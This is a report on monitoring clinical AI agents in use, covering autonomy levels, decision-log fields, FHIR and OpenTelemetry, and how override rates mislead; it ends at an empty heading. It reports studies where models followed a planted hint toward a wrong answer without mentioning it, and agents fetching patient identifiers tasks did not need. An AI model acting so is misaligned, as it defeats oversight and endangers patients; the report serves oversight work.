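# Monitoring clinical AI agents in use: decision logs, clinician overrides, patient outcomes and privacy

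## What a deployed clinical AI agent does and what monitoring is for

A clinical AI agent is software that gathers patient information and recommends or carries out steps of care, such as renewing a prescription, changing a dose or ordering a follow-up test. It is usually built on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Monitoring an agent means collecting evidence about how it behaves with real patients and using that evidence to decide whether to keep it running, change it or stop it. Much of the evidence is telemetry, data that a system automatically records about its own operation and sends to the people monitoring it. The rest comes from what clinicians did with the agent's recommendations and what happened to the patients afterwards.

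Hospitals have used risk scores, a simpler kind of AI, for years. A sepsis model, for example, takes in a set list of measurements and returns a number. An agent goes through several steps, which can differ from one patient to the next. In *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, Dinc and Ardic give the example of an agent for optimising a patient's anticoagulation (blood-thinning treatment). It can retrieve guidelines, assess bleeding risk, check for drug interactions and recommend a monitoring programme. Ardic (2026) distinguishes agents by their planning towards a goal, use of tools and adaptation to intermediate results, and treats memory as optional.

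The tools are typically functions of the electronic health record, such as fetching laboratory results, managing a medication order or updating the chart, so the agent does a good deal before it gives an answer. *Accessed, never disclosed* (2026) describes an experiment on whether agents call up a patient's direct identifiers for tasks that do not need them, and points out that a reviewer who reads only the final answer can miss this access entirely. The output is also harder to score than a risk prediction. Anyone can check a predicted risk of 30% against what happened to a few hundred patients, but a clinician has to read a paragraph of advice to judge its quality. The agent may also change over time, because its vendor can replace the underlying model.

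The rest of this report uses the example of a hypothetical agent that proposes changes to blood-pressure medicines at 20 clinics. Each clinic gets 300 recommendations a month, for a total of 6,000, and no change takes effect until a clinician approves it. An override occurs when the clinician rejects or materially changes a recommendation. The override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of recommendations that clinicians reviewed. Simulation before launch predicted a rate of 8%, or 480 overrides a month across all clinics and 24 at each one. The agent sometimes escalates a case, meaning that it hands the case to a clinician without making a recommendation, perhaps because the readings conflict. If the agent escalates more of its hard cases, the override rate can fall even though the agent has not improved.

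### Five levels of autonomy

These signals vary with how much the agent may do alone. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, November 2026) sets out a five-level gradient of authority. The levels apply to a particular task and action within a particular workflow, so one product can sit at several levels at once. The signals in the right-hand column follow from who acts and who reviews first.

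| Level | What the agent may do | Signals available to a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| A0, informational support | Supply information | Questions asked, records retrieved, user ratings, errors that turn up when someone checks answers against the chart. There is nothing to override |
| A1, advisory decision support | Recommend, while the clinician acts separately | The same, plus whether the clinician's own order matched the advice. Many overrides are silent, and the monitor has to infer them |
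| A2, human-confirmed execution | Prepare an action that runs only once a clinician authorises it for that patient | An explicit approval, edit or rejection in every case, and the time it took |
| A3, bounded delegated action | Act within set limits, with no authorisation case by case | Escalations, later reversals by clinicians, audits of sampled cases, incident reports, patient outcomes |
| A4, adaptive autonomous management | Manage care autonomously and adapt as it goes | The same as A3, though single decisions are harder to judge apart from the whole course of treatment |

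The blood-pressure agent prepares the order and a clinician's approval releases it, so the agent is at level A2. This is the best level for counting overrides. If the clinics moved the agent to A3, nobody would review recommendations before they took effect, so the denominator of the override rate would drop to zero. Clinicians could audit one case in twenty afterwards, which is 300 cases a month. If they disagreed at the old rate of 8%, they would record 24 disagreements a month instead of 480, and each would concern a dose that the patient might already be taking.

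Partial delegation can raise the measured override rate even when the agent has not changed. In *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025) propose that an AI should act alone on a subset of cases and support clinicians on the others. If 4,000 of the 6,000 monthly recommendations are easy and clinicians override 3% of them, while they override 18% of the 2,000 hard ones, there are 120 plus 360 overrides, or 480 in total, a rate of 8%. If the agent then handles the easy cases alone, the measured rate rises to 18% because it now covers only the hard ones.

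The American Medical Association's non-binding framework for agentic AI starts from the principle that an AI should earn clinical authority through evidence and keep it through demonstrated performance, as Kallur reports in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*. A low override rate at A2 is an obvious candidate for the evidence that earns A3. But the clinics stop getting override data once they grant A3, so they need other evidence to decide whether the AI should keep that authority. Liu and Liu regard greater autonomy as optional and accept that A1 or A2 may remain the right level for a task. Utah's draft law makes the same distinction, sorting clinical AI largely by whether a clinician reviews before the system acts, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026).

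### Why testing before launch is not enough

A test before launch covers one version of the agent, one set of patients and the uses the testers thought of, all of which change once the agent is deployed.

The system's version changes most abruptly. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) notes that providers release new models, organisations adjust their prompts (the standing instructions to the model) and the documents the model draws on change over time. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) adds that the system's tools and the templates of the records it reads can also change. Hospitals may not always know about these changes. *Update Opacity* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a triage system's behaviour towards elderly patients shifts after an update. Four days later, a doctor unaware of the shift follows the system's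 advice and sends a patient for observation instead of the comprehensive care the patient should have received. The patient deteriorates. The vendor can show that the system stayed within its approved limits throughout, but there is no evidence that the doctor was told about the shift.

Patients and practice change more slowly. Drift is a change over time in the patients, the data, the agent or the practice around it that alters performance. A risk score is almost certain to drift, because its developers fitted it to one population and that population changes. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, argue that this reasoning does not apply to language models, because nobody trained the model for that task in that population and so there is no original fit to decay. They attribute variation in performance to prompts, advancing medical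 knowledge, cultural shifts and the setting of use. This seems right, but they also expect a model to behave differently across populations in ways that are hard to predict. A clinic whose case mix (the proportions of different kinds of patient or request) changes therefore still has to check the model's performance, and it cannot assume it knows what it will find.

Kellogg and colleagues recommend monitoring shared capabilities, such as summarisation, across all the tasks that use them. In their example, three summarising tools each omit information too rarely for anyone to see a pattern, but pooling the omissions shows that they occur when the input exceeds a certain length. They concede that very high-risk applications will probably also need their own monitoring. An agent that changes medicines seems to be such an application.

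Performance figures vary once a system is in use. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a COVID-19 diagnostic model whose area under the curve (a measure of how well a model ranks patients, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) varied modestly over 19 weeks of use, from 0.66 to 0.74, with an average of about 0.70. The same review cites a voice-based monitoring system that completed 94% of its questions about daily activities but fewer than 10% of its questions about treatments. An average over all questions would have hidden that failure. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) reports that a model for predicting patient attendance got worse during severe weather, which most test sets don't include.

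Sometimes the test measures the wrong thing. *AI Monitoring*, from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, a US non-profit, describes a heart-failure readmission model that cleared the usual threshold for area under the curve. When the oversight committee asked how often the model's high-risk flags were correct, it learned that they were right less than half the time. A team that gets ten alerts a week and sees one or two of those patients readmitted will soon ignore the alerts.

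Shadow mode closes part of the gap. The hospital runs the agent on real cases and logs its output without showing it to anyone who treats the patient. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) places this silent testing between validation on old records and controlled studies in the workflow, followed by surveillance after deployment. Shadow mode tests the agent on current patients and the current record system at no risk to anyone. But clinicians never see or act on the recommendations, so it produces no data on overrides or on how the agent's advice affects patients.

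Many hospitals nonetheless do little to monitor their AI after launch. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* reports that 58.1% of hospitals in a national US sample monitored their AI after implementation in 2024, and that most of those had no continuous drift detection. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. These figures cover healthcare AI in general. For agents, Ardic finds relatively little prospective evaluation of any kind in routine practice.

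### System integrity, performance and impact

Stanford Health Care is one of the places that does monitor, and its scheme is a useful way to sort the signals. Keyes, Callahan and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*, divide the work into three parts:

- System integrity asks whether the system is running, whether it throws errors, and whether changes in the surrounding computer systems have had unintended effects.
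- Performance asks whether its behaviour stays accurate as medical practice, and therefore the input data, change.
- Impact asks whether it still benefits clinicians and patients.

For the blood-pressure agent, the corresponding questions are whether it received the latest kidney results, whether it proposed a sensible dose, and whether patients' blood pressure came down without harm. A good answer to one does not guarantee a good answer to the next. If a laboratory feed drops potassium results, the agent may keep issuing recommendations without producing an error code. A Stanford monitoring plan also specifies when someone reviews each metric, who must act if it changes and what they should do.

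*Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes the scheme as applied to ChatEHR, Stanford's system for giving a language model access to a patient's record. ChatEHR includes seven automations, each with a fixed task. To monitor system integrity, the team logs response times, the amount of text processed and error codes. It also periodically re-extracts some of the test patients' records to catch failures in data retrieval. When a vendor updates or retires a model, the team reruns the benchmark of every automation that depends on it.

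The team measures performance by asking clinicians, in the course of their work, whether they agree with the automation. Their feedback was 81% positive for the automation that flags patients who may suit hospice care. To measure impact, the team checked what happened next and found that only 20% of the patients whom clinicians confirmed went on to an inpatient hospice referral. There may be good reasons for that, such as patients declining, but the agreement rate alone would not have revealed it. An agreement rate also means different things for different automations. The one that screens for surgical infections has a target of 10%, because the team designed it to catch nearly every possible case and let a trained reviewer discard the false positives. Some automations have no performance figure because they went live before the team was consistently collecting feedback.

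ChatEHR also has an open chat window, for which benchmarks proved insufficient because users could ask anything. The team sorted the logged queries into 849 clusters of medical tasks to see how people used it. About 5% of users left ratings, and two-thirds of those ratings were positive. When the team checked 719 summaries against the underlying records, it found an average of 2.33 unsupported claims per summary. Of these, 0.73 had no basis in the record and 1.60 contradicted it. Meanwhile, 72.6% of ratings for summaries of a patient's history were positive. The same method had found 2.49 unsupported claims per summary in the earlier pilot, so the pilot was a fair guide in this case.

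IHI gives clinicians' adoption of a tool its own heading, whereas Stanford counts usage under impact. IHI also has no separate heading for system integrity, so Stanford's version seems a safer starting point for an agent that depends on half a dozen data feeds.

### From a single decision to a correction

Monitoring repeats six steps: log, link, anonymise, aggregate, compare and act. For example, the agent at one of the twenty clinics might recommend raising a patient's daily dose of lisinopril, a common blood-pressure medicine, from 10 to 20 milligrams.

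The clinic *logs* the decision, recording the agent's input, its action, its version and what people did next. In this case the clinician approved. A few weeks later the clinic *links* that entry to what followed, such as a new blood-pressure reading, a potassium test or a hospital admission. Then it *anonymises* the record, so that no one can identify the patient by any means reasonably likely to be used. Linking has to come first, because the clinic can't find out how the patient fared once it has removed the identity.

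Next the clinics *aggregate* their records. A harmful error that occurs once in 1,000 recommendations will appear at a single clinic about once every three months, and the staff may well dismiss it as bad luck. Across all twenty clinics, it will appear six times a month. The monitoring team can then *compare* the pooled figures with the simulation prediction, with earlier months and with one another. An override rate of 10%, for example, would mean 600 overrides a month when the simulation had predicted 480. The team can't tell from the count alone whether the agent has got worse, the patients are sicker, the clinicians have become stricter or the simulation was wrong from the start.

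Finally, someone has to act on what monitoring finds. For some systems in Europe this is also a legal requirement, and *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* bases its monitoring stage on Article 72 of that act. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) suggests weekly or monthly reviews, plus extra ones after an incident, a sudden shift in performance or a system update. The scoping review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found monitoring more actionable when it included a way to make corrections, and the corrections it lists range from changing which cases go to the system to replacing the model. Each correction creates a new version of the system, so the log has to record which version made each decision. Otherwise, the next month's override rate will mix decisions from the old and new versions.

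## What the decision log records

A decision log is the record of a single agent decision. *A global log for medical AI* introduces MedLog, a protocol that is a reasonable template for such logs. MedLog creates a record for every call to a model, with nine fields: header (including time and identifier), model, user, target (usually a patient), inputs, internal artefacts, outputs, outcomes and feedback. The software sends a first message when the call starts, then adds to the record with later messages under the same identifier. This means the clinic still has evidence of the call if the model crashes halfway. It also lets staff add an outcome weeks later.

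One recommendation may take several model calls, so a second identifier links all the calls in a run. The log grows quickly. In a MedLog pilot in Bern, one intensive-care model generated 223,840 records from 212 patients in 114 days.

The table gives hypothetical entries for the blood-pressure agent's recommendation to increase a patient's daily lisinopril from 10 to 20 milligrams. Lisinopril can raise blood potassium, and too much potassium can disturb the heart's rhythm, so the agent needs a recent potassium result.

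| Field | Entry for this decision | Failure it exposes | What goes unseen without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case code and run identifier | C-4471, run 1 | Two runs on the same patient that end in different doses | Repeat runs pass for separate patients |
| Time | Tuesday, 09:14:07 | Errors that cluster before the morning's laboratory results arrive | A three-hour fault vanishes into the monthly average |
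| Versions of model, prompt and tools | Model of 3 March, prompt 14, record connector 2.6 | A jump in overrides after an update | Results from old and new versions mix |
| Data retrieved | Three readings averaging 152/94; creatinine, 9 days old; potassium, 7 months old | A dose that rests on an outdated result | The dose looks sensible, and nobody checks its basis |
| Data missing | No potassium result from the past 90 days | A recommendation made without a necessary test | "Normal" and "never measured" look alike |
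| Tool calls and errors | Five calls; one laboratory look-up timed out, then succeeded | A failing data feed, or access to data the task did not need | The agent gets the blame for a broken connection |
| Options considered | Raise lisinopril, add amlodipine, repeat the readings, escalate | A safer option missing from the list | Reviewers cannot separate a rejected option from an overlooked one |
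| Stated confidence | 85% | Overconfidence, if only 70% of such recommendations prove right | Confident errors look like hesitant ones |
| Action | Draft order for 20 mg daily | Advice for 20 mg alongside an order for 40 mg | A sound explanation hides a wrong order |
| Escalation reason | None | A surge of escalations with one cause | Missing data and conflicting readings look like the same problem |
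| Clinician response and time taken | Approved unchanged after 9 seconds | Rejections, edits and very fast approvals | Recommendations nobody opened pass for accepted ones |
| Outcome key | K-90312 | Harm that follows an approved recommendation | Approved errors count as successes |

This order counts as an acceptance in the override rate. Only the data fields show that the potassium result was seven months old. The clinician may have missed this or may already have known the patient well, and a reader can't tell which from the nine seconds alone.

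### Versions, inputs and missing data

The version field has to cover more than the model, because changing the prompt alone can change many answers. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026) reports that prompting MedGemma, a medical language model, to reason step by step changed its answers on 1,262 of 4,183 questions, or about 30%. Accuracy fell by only 5.7 percentage points, because 750 answers went from right to wrong and 512 from wrong to right. A clinic that logged only the model's name could not tell from its log which prompt had been used.

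In *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine*, Li and Plebani (2026) ask for each laboratory value to be recorded with its unit, the measurement procedure, the instrument platform, its calibration status and the reference interval. They also want a record of how software converted units and handled missing values. A model that works with results from one platform may do worse with results from another, even when the test has the same name and unit. If one of the twenty clinics replaces its analyser and the agent's recommendations change that week, the monitoring team should be able to connect the two from the log.

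The age of the data can matter as much as the values. The Bern pilot monitored BEACON, a model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure. Among patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours, BEACON's predicted risk fell as the time since their last laboratory measurement grew from under 2 hours to over 22. Patients with old results therefore looked safer than they were. This pattern was visible in the MedLog records, though clinicians at the bedside had no way to notice it.

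The clinicians had complained of frequent alarms just after admission, and 16.5% of all logged alarms did occur in the first hour. These early alarms were about as common in patients who stayed stable as in those who later deteriorated, so the hospital stopped sending them to physicians.

In the blood-pressure agent's log, the entry "potassium missing" is too vague. If nobody had tested the patient, the clinic should order a test. If a recent result existed but the look-up failed, someone has to repair the connector. If the agent never requested the result, the fault is probably in its prompt or tools.

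### Slow responses, failed look-ups and refusals

The log should also cover cases that never produce a recommendation. Suppose a clinic sends the agent 330 cases in a month and gets its usual 300 recommendations. A log of recommendations alone would look normal, but it would omit the other 30 cases, which might have been escalated, timed out or been refused by the model.

Unlike an escalation, a refusal does not pass the case to a clinician, who may not know that it is waiting. Software that records refusals as escalations makes the agent look more careful than it is. Refusals can also affect some groups of patients more than others. If the model declined most requests that mentioned pregnancy, the override rate would mostly exclude pregnant patients.

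Latency, the time between a request and the response, affects safety when clinicians stop waiting. Even when the average is 20 seconds, one case in twenty may take three minutes, and by then the clinician has written a prescription without the agent. The team therefore needs to track the slowest cases as well as the average. It should also count failed look-ups by tool and by clinic, including those that succeed on a second try, because a rise in retries can be an early sign that a data feed is failing.

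### What FHIR and OpenTelemetry can carry

Clinics can take some of these fields from FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a format published by the health data standards organisation HL7. FHIR divides a health record into "resources" such as a test result or a medication order. Two resource types suit a decision log. AuditEvent records an event such as a search or a change, and Provenance records where a piece of data came from.

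In an example from the Uzbekistan Digital Health Platform, an AuditEvent for a record search holds the time, the patient, a code for "read" and an outcome of "success". A failed potassium look-up would fit the same structure with a different outcome. According to HL7, servers would not generally allow these entries to be changed or deleted, which makes them good evidence after an incident. But access is typically limited to security, privacy and system administration, so a clinic would have to arrange access for its safety team. HL7's *Resource Profile* (2026), dated 31 July 2026, is a draft AuditEvent profile specifically for AI executions.

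HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR* requires every resource containing data that an AI has produced or altered to carry the code AIAST, for "Artificial Intelligence asserted". The code doesn't identify the AI or show whether a clinician checked its work. A separate Provenance record can name the AI system and its version, the prompt, the clinical data the system received and the human reviewer. If prompt 14 turned out to be faulty, the clinics could use these records to find every order it had affected. But Provenance is optional in the current working build, which HL7 has not yet authorised as a publication, so the twenty clinics would have to require it themselves.

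According to Health Samurai's *Agents on FHIR* (2026), the engineer Malte Sussdorff already has the guide in use at two German practices with about ten doctors. His software turns speech into text, and a language model then extracts data for a doctor to approve. The guide does not yet explain how to record such a chain of AI steps. Sussdorff's team saves the transcript as a separate resource with its own Provenance, so that a reviewer can tell a transcription error from an extraction error. An agent with half a dozen steps would likewise need a separate record for each step.

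OpenTelemetry is an open standard for software telemetry. Its basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* provide fields for the agent's version, the type of any error, the amount of text processed and the reason the model stopped. The last field can show that an answer was cut off at its length limit, perhaps before a warning about potassium. Separate fields record the model that the software requested and the model that responded. A difference between them might be the clinic's first sign that a vendor has switched versions.

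By default, though, these conventions leave out the instructions to the model and the messages it received, unless someone opts in to recording them. This protects privacy, but a reviewer who knows only that a call took four seconds and ended normally cannot judge a dose. The field names may also change. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the conventions moved to their own repository in June 2026 and had no official release by 21 August.

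Neither standard is a complete clinical log. OpenTelemetry is designed for software of every kind, so the clinics have to add their own fields for the age of a test result, the reason for an escalation and the clinician's response. The gap in FHIR matters more for monitoring, because its AI label attaches to data in the record. If the clinics save only approved orders, a rejected recommendation leaves no order to label, and many of the 480 overrides that simulation predicted each month would go unrecorded. The clinics should therefore keep a separate decision log that stores the identifiers of the matching FHIR entries and OpenTelemetry spans. This log will contain patient data, so they have to protect it like the health record, remove identities before sharing it and keep it for as long as the law requires.

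### Decision2Care and the options not taken

When a language-model agent lists the options it considered, that list is itself generated text. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called Decision2Care that makes its decisions without writing any text. At each step, a decision model assigns a probability to every option on a menu, such as which test to order or which diagnosis to record. A separate program then follows fixed rules, taking the most probable action and ordering a test when the probability that the patient needs it reaches 0.5. Decision2Care logs each question put to the model, the patient information available at that moment, all the probabilities and the rule. A reviewer can ask the model any of these questions again with the same information.

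In one test case, a patient had upper abdominal pain shortly after gallbladder surgery. Based on the history alone, the model assigned a probability of 0.89 to gallbladder inflammation, even though the gallbladder had been removed, and 0.05 to pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lungs. The probability of embolism was 0.45 after an abdominal scan and 0.96 after a chest scan. A log of only the final answer would include the correct diagnosis but omit the initial error.

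Bao and colleagues ran the auditable system five times on each of 546 records of past emergency admissions to one Boston hospital, covering 12 diseases. It identified the recorded diagnosis in 86.5% of cases, in a median of 2.2 seconds. MIRA-v2, a text-based agent, took more than 90 seconds and scored 86.1%, 89.9% and 91.7% with three different language models. Gallbladder inflammation accounted for more than half of the accuracy gap between the auditable system and MIRA-v2 with the two better models. A different decision model did much better on that disease, so the weakness may not be inherent to the auditable design.

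The speed let the researchers remove evidence and rerun the diagnosis. Without results for the enzymes lipase and amylase, accuracy fell by 54 percentage points in the pancreatitis cases that had them. Removing routine blood tests, the physical examination or vital signs changed overall accuracy by 1.3 points or less. These reruns are much better evidence of what the diagnosis depended on than the running list of probabilities. The list alone can't prove what drove an action, because Decision2Care produces it through separate queries that don't affect what it does next.

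The system's confidence scores were useful for deciding which cases a clinician should check. With a cut-off of 0.70, the system kept 269 cases and got 265 of them right. It flagged the rest for review, and those included 67 of its 71 errors. The researchers traced each of the other four errors to a single imaging report, at which the system's confidence had jumped. When they removed the report, the diagnosis became correct in three of the four cases. In the fourth, the system had never ordered a pancreatic enzyme test. Adding the lipase result did not correct the diagnosis, but it lowered the confidence to 0.62, which would have sent the case to a clinician.

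Drug orders, which are closer to the blood-pressure agent's work, leave the same kind of record. For a patient with appendicitis and a listed allergy to the antibiotic cefaclor, Decision2Care first chose a regimen containing ceftriaxone, then tried cefazolin, and its allergy check flagged both. The third regimen passed. Across 355 correctly diagnosed admissions, an average of 88.2% of its drug decisions followed guidelines, compared with 81.4% for the care the hospital documented on the first day.

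These results come from old records, and no clinician used the system on a live patient. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that each hospital would have to validate the confidence thresholds on its own patients. Because the model chooses from fixed menus, it cannot invent a test that doesn't exist, but it also cannot choose one that the designers left out. A fixed menu of doses, drugs, repeat measurements and escalation seems feasible for the blood-pressure agent because its task is narrow.

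### Written reasoning as evidence

Most language-model agents can produce a written explanation for a decision, but it may not be faithful, meaning that it may not reflect what actually produced the answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that a model's reasoning can be complete and correct without having caused its answer. A reviewer who checks such reasoning against a list of clinical criteria would give it full marks. To find the cause, someone has to change the input and see whether the answer changes.

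Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave 100 medical exam questions to three models from 2025 (ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5). They asked each model for an answer with its reasoning, then blanked out one reasoning step at a time and asked again. Only about 10% of the steps changed the answer when blanked out.

That figure probably overstates the problem. If a patient has five high blood-pressure readings, removing any one will not change the recommendation, even though the five together are the reason for it. Afolabi and colleagues also found that removing a step corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it made right answers wrong. But ChatGPT-5 had only eight wrong answers to correct, and its overall accuracy fell slightly when steps were missing.

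Their experiment with hints is more troubling for anyone who relies on the models' explanations. The researchers added a line to the question that named a wrong option as correct. Claude chose that option in 80% of cases, ChatGPT in 74% and Gemini in 85%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time, while those of ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did. The software that counted these mentions may have missed subtle ones, but it agreed with human readers in spot checks. Another irrelevant cue had little effect, as the models showed almost no preference for position B when the correct answer to the example questions was always there.

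Afolabi and colleagues also describe two studies from 2025 that support the same conclusion. In one, accuracy dropped substantially when researchers replaced the correct exam answer with "None of the other answers", which suggests that the models had relied partly on familiar patterns. The other tested seven kinds of hint and found no model that performed well, resisted the hints and was also open about them. All of these tests used exam questions, and newer models may behave differently, so the percentages don't transfer directly to an agent that adjusts medicines.

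A patient's chart often contains hints about what to prescribe. Suppose that an earlier note contains the line "will probably need 20 mg", and the agent proposes 20 milligrams, citing a guideline and three blood-pressure readings. A reviewer who has only this explanation would have no reason to consider the note. If the log also records the agent's inputs, the reviewer can see that the agent retrieved it. This does not prove that the note determined the dose, but the reviewer can remove the note and run the case again to see whether the proposal changes.

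Reviewers can still check an agent's written reasoning against the rest of the log. If an explanation mentions a recent normal potassium result but the agent retrieved only a seven-month-old one, the explanation is wrong. The reasoning may also contradict itself. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* describes an error in which MedGemma recognised organophosphate poisoning and identified atropine as the antidote, but kept deliberating and chose neostigmine, which would have made the poisoning worse. Reviewers learn much less from an explanation with no such flaws, because a model can write a convincing one for a decision that it reached some other way.

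A language model can give different answers to identical inputs, so the clinic should rerun the case several times both with and without the note. If the agent proposes the higher dose in 19 of 20 runs with the note and in 18 of 20 without it, the note probably made little difference. If it does so in only 6 of 20 runs without the note, the note mattered a great deal, even if the agent's explanation never mentions it. The clinic can run this test only if it has saved the full inputs and the prompt, and only while the vendor still offers the same version of the model. It should rerun a suspicious case within days rather than wait for the quarterly review.

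## What clinician override rates show and hide

A clinician approves, edits or rejects each recommendation from the blood-pressure agent, so the monitoring team can easily calculate an override rate from the decision log. But the rate depends on the clinicians as well as the agent, and two clinics with identical decisions in a month can report different rates if they count overrides differently.

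### Counting overrides

The override rate is a share of the recommendations that clinicians reviewed, which may be far fewer than the agent made. Suppose one of the twenty clinics gets its usual 300 recommendations, all of which appear in the clinicians' work queue. The clinicians open 240 of them, and in 200 cases they look at the readings and record a decision. They reject 14, change the drug or dose in 10 and make small edits to another 30, such as moving a tablet from morning to evening.

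| What the clinic counts as an override | Out of 300 shown | Out of 240 opened | Out of 200 reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejections (14) | 4.7% | 5.8% | 7.0% |
| Rejections and material changes (24) | 8.0% | 10.0% | 12.0% |
| Rejections and all edits (54) | 18.0% | 22.5% | 27.0% |

The simulation prediction was for reviewed recommendations, so this clinic should divide by those, which gives 12%. Dividing by all the recommendations shown gives 8%, which appears to match the prediction exactly but counts recommendations that nobody read, and these provide no evidence about the quality of the advice. The clinic should still report those 100 cases separately, because clinicians may have stopped opening recommendations that they no longer trust.

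How partial edits are counted can matter even more. AI Consult is a language-model tool that checks clinicians' notes at Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Kenya. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of family physicians reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts. Clinicians had followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The override rate is therefore 23.2% if partial compliance counts as acceptance, and 80.5% if it counts as an override. The twenty clinics should agree in advance on what makes a change material. A sensible rule would count any change to the drug, dose, frequency or accompanying tests.

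Edit rates also need a human baseline, because clinicians edit each other's work too. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, physicians revised summaries of 100 hospital stays to bring them up to a quality standard. Their edits averaged 31.5% for summaries written by a language model and 44.8% for those written by other physicians. The model's 31.5% would look like a poor result without that comparison.

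Output that clinicians don't use is even harder to interpret. MedAgentBrief is an agent that drafts the part of a discharge summary describing what happened during the patient's stay. According to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*, 11 physicians at one Stanford inpatient unit tried it for ten weeks in 2025. The agent wrote new drafts every night, 1,274 in total for 384 discharges, and physicians used its text in 57% of the discharges. In the other 43%, some physicians may have read the draft and rejected it, while others may never have opened the email containing it, so 43% is not an override rate.

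Physicians gave safety feedback on 100 summaries. They reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and invented content in 2, but saw no potential for harm in 88. They rated one as likely to cause moderate harm, though two independent investigators concluded that it posed no risk. Stanford University (2026) describes the summaries as safe, a strong conclusion from this sample. Physicians left the draft out of the final document in 165 discharges, but only 12 of the 100 reports concerned those drafts. If physicians tended to leave out the worst drafts, the feedback mostly missed them. Even if the 100 summaries had been a random sample, finding no severe harm would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

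### Right and wrong overrides

Hospitals have counted overrides for decades, mostly of pop-up warnings about drug interactions and allergies. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review in which clinicians overrode 46% to 96% of medication alerts. These warnings came from older systems and are a poor guide to how often clinicians will override a language-model agent. But they established the habit of treating an override as a sign that the software was wrong. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026), for instance, compares its own alerts with drug alerts by assuming that override rates are close to false-alert rates.

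That assumption fails because clinicians reject good advice and accept bad advice. Correct advice can also be unhelpful. Vyonne Njeri, a clinician who uses AI Consult, finds its recommendations helpful about half the time and rarely wrong, according to Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026).

Singh and colleagues sort overrides by cause:

- The clinician knows something that the agent doesn't, such as that the patient has stopped taking the tablets.
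- The clinician has the same information and disagrees.
- The clinician agrees but has no time to act during the visit.
- A clinic protocol takes precedence.
- The clinician lacks the skill or confidence to carry out the recommendation.

In an example from Singh and colleagues, 35 of 50 primary care clinicians decline to start a recommended heart-failure drug because they are unsure how to manage it. A developer who took those overrides as evidence against the advice would remove a correct recommendation, when the clinicians needed training. Singh and colleagues work for a company, Altitude, and have not yet published a validation of their framework. Clinicians do not label their overrides by cause, so someone has to infer it. Still, the framework's categories are useful for deciding what counts as an agent error. If a patient isn't taking the lisinopril he already has, a recommendation to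 double the dose is wrong, however reasonable it looked from the chart. The monitoring team should count it as an error and record missing information as the cause.

With errors defined in this way, the override rate *r* is

*r* = *e*·*s* + (1 − *e*)·*f*

where *e* is the share of the agent's recommendations that are wrong, *s* is the share of those errors that clinicians catch, and *f* is the share of correct recommendations that they reject. The product *e*·*s* gives the overrides that were right, and (1 − *e*)·*f* gives those that were wrong. The override rate equals the error rate if clinicians catch every error and never reject good advice. Otherwise the two can match only by coincidence.

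The table applies the formula to the agent's 6,000 monthly recommendations, assuming that clinicians review all of them.

| | Better agent, attentive clinicians | Worse agent, less attentive clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate (*e*) | 5% | 10% |
| Share of errors caught (*s*) | 80% | 42% |
| Share of correct advice rejected (*f*) | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Wrong recommendations | 300 | 600 |
| Errors caught | 240 | 252 |
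| Correct recommendations rejected | 239 | 227 |
| Total overrides | 479 | 479 |
| Override rate | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| **Errors approved** | **60** | **348** |

Both columns match the simulation prediction of 480 overrides almost exactly, yet nearly six times as many errors reach patients in the right-hand column. Checking the overrides would not reveal the problem, because about 50% of them were right with the better agent and 53% with the worse one. The difference is in the 5,521 approvals, of which 1.1% were wrong with the better agent and 6.3% with the worse one. An agreement rate is 1 − *r*, so the agreement figures from Utah's prescription-renewal pilot need the same caution.

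A catch rate of 42% for harmful recommendations is plausible. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 1,469 records from 2024, when Penda was using an earlier version of AI Consult. Reviewers found harmful recommendations in 115 records, and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the clinician's final notes. The other 48, or 42%, did not. But clinicians made no changes to 62% of the notes in the audit. Some of the harmful advice probably stayed out because the clinician ignored everything the tool suggested, so clinicians may have recognised less than 42% of it as harmful.

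### AI Consult at Penda Health

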